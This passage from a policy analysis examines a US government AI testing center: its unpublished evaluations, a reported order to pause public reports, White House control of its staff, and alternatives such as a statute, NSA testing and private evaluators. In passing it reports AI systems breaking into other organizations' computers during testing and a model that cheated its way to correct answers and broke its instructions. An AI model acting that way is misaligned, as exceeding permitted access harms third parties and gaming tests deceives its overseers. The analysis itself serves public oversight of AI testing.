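On competence, then, the record is good. The staff made sensible choices and admitted most of the weaknesses that a critic would look for.

### Major models without a published test

The center does not appear to have published a report devoted to any of nine major American AI models. This list is rough because there is no official one. Eight are models that the center had compared with Chinese models in its reports by July 2026: GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, and Claude Mythos Preview. The ninth is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic said the institute had tested.

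With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 added, the list has eleven major American models, and the office published dedicated tests of two of them, both in 2024. The true share is lower because the list leaves out models from Google, Meta and xAI and any released after July 2026.

By 5 May 2026, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, and had published six, or about one in seven at most. NIST's wording suggests that the 40 were tests under agreements with developers, in which case the published share was closer to one in twenty.

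A lack of staff cannot explain most of this gap, since the center had already done the testing and could have published a page of scores without the weeks of work a full technical report takes. The reasons may include the terms of the agreements, national security, and the center's need to stay on good terms with developers. NIST has not said which matters most.

The center published some results for American models only as a comparison for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Its GLM-5.2 report gave ExploitBench scores of 57 percent for Mythos Preview, 41 percent for GPT-5.5 and 38 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. Most outsiders could not have measured this themselves, because the center had tested versions with some safeguards switched off. The center published no assessment of what Mythos Preview could do in biology.

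Britain's AI Security Institute published its own hacking results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in July 2026. The center reported on the same two models with about an eighth of the British institute's budget, so it could keep up with a much larger office when it was free to choose the model and publish the results.

That summer there were also reports that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each broken into other organizations' computers during testing. The public learned of these incidents from the companies and the press, not from the government's testing office. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) cited them as a reason for regular testing against public safety benchmarks. He argued that AI systems were becoming more capable while the capacity to check them was not growing. Taylor's author biography credits him with establishing the center at NIST,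 and he now runs an AI company.

### The reported order to stop publishing

On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June. The center would continue to test models and share its findings with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized the story.

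In that order, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. Some officials thought he had given a new group work the center was already doing. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was reportedly among those who told the center to stop publishing.

The officials had a serious reason to be cautious. They worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to help make biological weapons, and a detailed public report could show attackers which model to use and for what. In 2024, when models were much weaker, the British institute withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a joint report but published the rest. A pause on all reports also holds back findings that would not help attackers.

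Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter on 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's expertise and wanted the center to work alongside the agency, but he asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible". He argued that public findings help American researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Four days later, his press office used stronger language in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

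The center published its next evaluation, of GLM-5.2, three weeks after Budd's letter, according to the date on its summary (CAISI, 2026). Reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 followed. There is no public evidence that the letter caused these publications.

It is hard to say what, if anything, the order stopped. Eleven weeks passed between the reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, but the center had earlier gone months without publishing an evaluation. It had published no report devoted to an American model since December 2024, almost 18 months before the order, so the order cannot be why it first stopped publishing them. The order may have blocked reports that the center was preparing, or it may have formalized an existing practice.

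The center still publishes methods and its findings on Chinese models, but not its tests of the American models that most Americans use. ABC News was right about this gap, which is the more important point, but went too far when it wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". Besides the three evaluations of Chinese models, the center has published advice on handling incidents during the training and testing of AI. On 24 November NIST released the center's draft guidance on measuring "uplift", or how much an AI system improves what a person can do, with comments due by 22 February 2027.

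### White House control of the staff

In October a White House official said the plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, under Kratsios and Cairncross, was meant to improve coordination. According to Reuters, the official said problems working with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

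Coordination was a problem. By then the Commerce Department, the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and several White House offices had some part in testing AI, and Trump had just made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responsible for coordinating AI policy. An office with no permanent director would have struggled to maintain its influence among them.

Some people who expect the move to help the center told ABC News that being closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. So far there is little sign of either. The White House asked for $28.0 million for FY2027 before the plan to move the officials became public, and Congress decides how much the center gets.

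Critics worry that the White House could politicize the center's findings, or change or tone them down to suit the technology industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding. But the center's senior officials would now answer to two men, one of whom, Cairncross, reportedly helped halt its reports in June. Readers of a favorable report on an American model would have to trust that he would also have let the center publish an unfavorable one.

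The center belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the Commerce Secretary could always give it orders, so it never had the independence of a court or a central bank. It did have some practical distance from politics, because it sat inside a measurement agency whose scientists routinely publish embarrassing results. An informal reporting line removes some of that distance and leaves outsiders with no written rules for judging how much remains.

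The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued in June that cuts to agencies, contradictory aims and openness to outside interests had already undermined confidence in the administration's ability to oversee AI risks.

### Whether a small tester can be credible

Critics of the center's budget sometimes suggest that an office so small cannot be a credible tester. Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

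1. Credible testing of frontier models takes a certain amount of staff, time and computing.
2. The center has about $10 million a year and probably a few dozen staff.
3. This is less than credible testing takes.
4. The center's tests are therefore not credible.

Testing AI models takes staff and money, but the amount depends on how much testing is done. Assessing one model for hacking takes far less than assessing every major release for every serious risk.

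The figures in the second premise are sound for the budget and rough for the staff.

The third premise relies on estimates such as IFP's, which found that the center would need at least $84 million a year for all its AI Action Plan tasks, or $26 million for a limited version. These figures support the claim that the center cannot do everything it has been assigned, but they don't show whether a particular test was good.

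An office can be too small for its whole job and still produce sound results on the models it does test. The GLM-5.2 report and the flaws that the center's testers found in ChatGPT Agent are examples. But if a small office publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no problem, found one and did not disclose it, or never tested the model.

The team's small size also affects how far a single result can be trusted. The 2024 reports show how much the choice of tests can affect results, and a team of about five has few people to repeat its work with different tests. The British institute provided that check in both cases, but the American office cannot count on it for every model.

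The argument also does not account for failures unrelated to size. A center with an $84 million budget would have received the same order in June 2026.

| Weakness | Main cause | Would more money cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few attempts at each task and heavy use of public tests | Budget and staff | Largely |
| Tests that leading models have outgrown | Staff time to write new ones | Largely |
| Several releases in the same week | Staff | Largely |
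| Only a short time with a model before release | Developers' schedules | Partly: a larger team could do more in the same time |
| A developer withholds a model | No legal power to demand it | No |
| Few published results on American models | Unclear: agreements, secrecy or caution | Probably not |
| An order to pause public reports | Political control | No |
| Senior staff answer to the White House | Political control | No |

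The constraints in the upper half of the table matter a great deal, since the institutes themselves cited short tests and limited resources as reasons for caution about their results. But doubling the budget without changing the constraints in the lower half would mostly produce more unpublished test results.

### A larger center with a statute

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that Congress should establish the institute permanently, fund it adequately and staff it with well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. A statute would make the institute harder to close, and a larger budget would fix most of the weaknesses caused by underfunding.

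It would not make the center independent of the president. The Federation of American Scientists argued that two Supreme Court decisions, *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter*, had newly limited the expertise and independence of federal agencies. *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of an independent commission, so Congress may not be able to protect a director from dismissal by setting a fixed term.

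Congress could more easily require the center to publish its results, for example through a public summary of every completed evaluation within 60 days of a model's release, with a classified annex for anything that would help an attacker. To suppress a result, the White House would then have to break the law or misuse the annex, which members of the intelligence committees could read. The requirement would cost very little, but developers might submit fewer models as long as testing remained voluntary.

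IFP also suggested that Congress create a foundation to support NIST, partly to help it recruit talented people. Such foundations usually raise private money, so Congress would need to bar AI companies from contributing. Otherwise, those companies could end up paying for the office that tests their products.

### A bigger role for the security agencies

The June order already points in this direction. The NSA has experienced hackers, secure computers, staff with clearances and a budget many times larger than the center's. It could probably test for cyberattacks at least as well as the center does.

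The order also called for a voluntary framework that would let companies give the government up to 30 days with a model before wider release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The center finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days, so 30 days is enough for one fairly broad assessment by a team that already has its tests. That deadline would be much harder to meet if three companies submitted models in the same month.

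This alternative is worse than the present center on publication by design, because the results are classified and the NSA's director decides when to share them with developers and researchers. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems as part of its job, so it may have reasons to keep newly discovered methods of attack secret. The process covers only hacking, leaving biology, chemistry and other risks to others.

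Budd's suggestion that the NSA and the center work together is more attractive than choosing between them. The NSA could handle the secret tests, and the center could publish whatever did not need to be secret. This would work only if the White House let the center publish.

### Private evaluators

Private groups have less trouble with government secrecy. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security firm Irregular tested the model's hacking abilities and found that it succeeded in some multistage attacks. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions. Because Z.ai had published the model, Irregular did not need the company's permission, and anyone can compare its findings with the center's.

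Closed models are harder for outside groups to test because they need the developer's consent. METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI models, have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with that consent.

A developer could let outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could see internal data over a long period. A government tester may instead get a finished model for a few weeks. But a company that chooses its own evaluator can usually end the arrangement, and it may insist on removing confidential material from what the evaluator publishes.

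The Federation of American Scientists objected that AI safety claims still depended entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside testers they had picked. That is overstated, because the center has also tested models, though few of the results are public. The federation proposed a federal clearinghouse that would assign auditors to models. This would reduce a company's influence over its auditor, but only if the company chose to join.

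The clearinghouse would also need government staff who could tell good auditors from poor ones. They would have to know how to set up a test, recognize a saturated benchmark and check a model's records for signs of cheating. The center is one of the few places in the government with such people, so a system of private auditors would reduce its workload but also compete for its staff.
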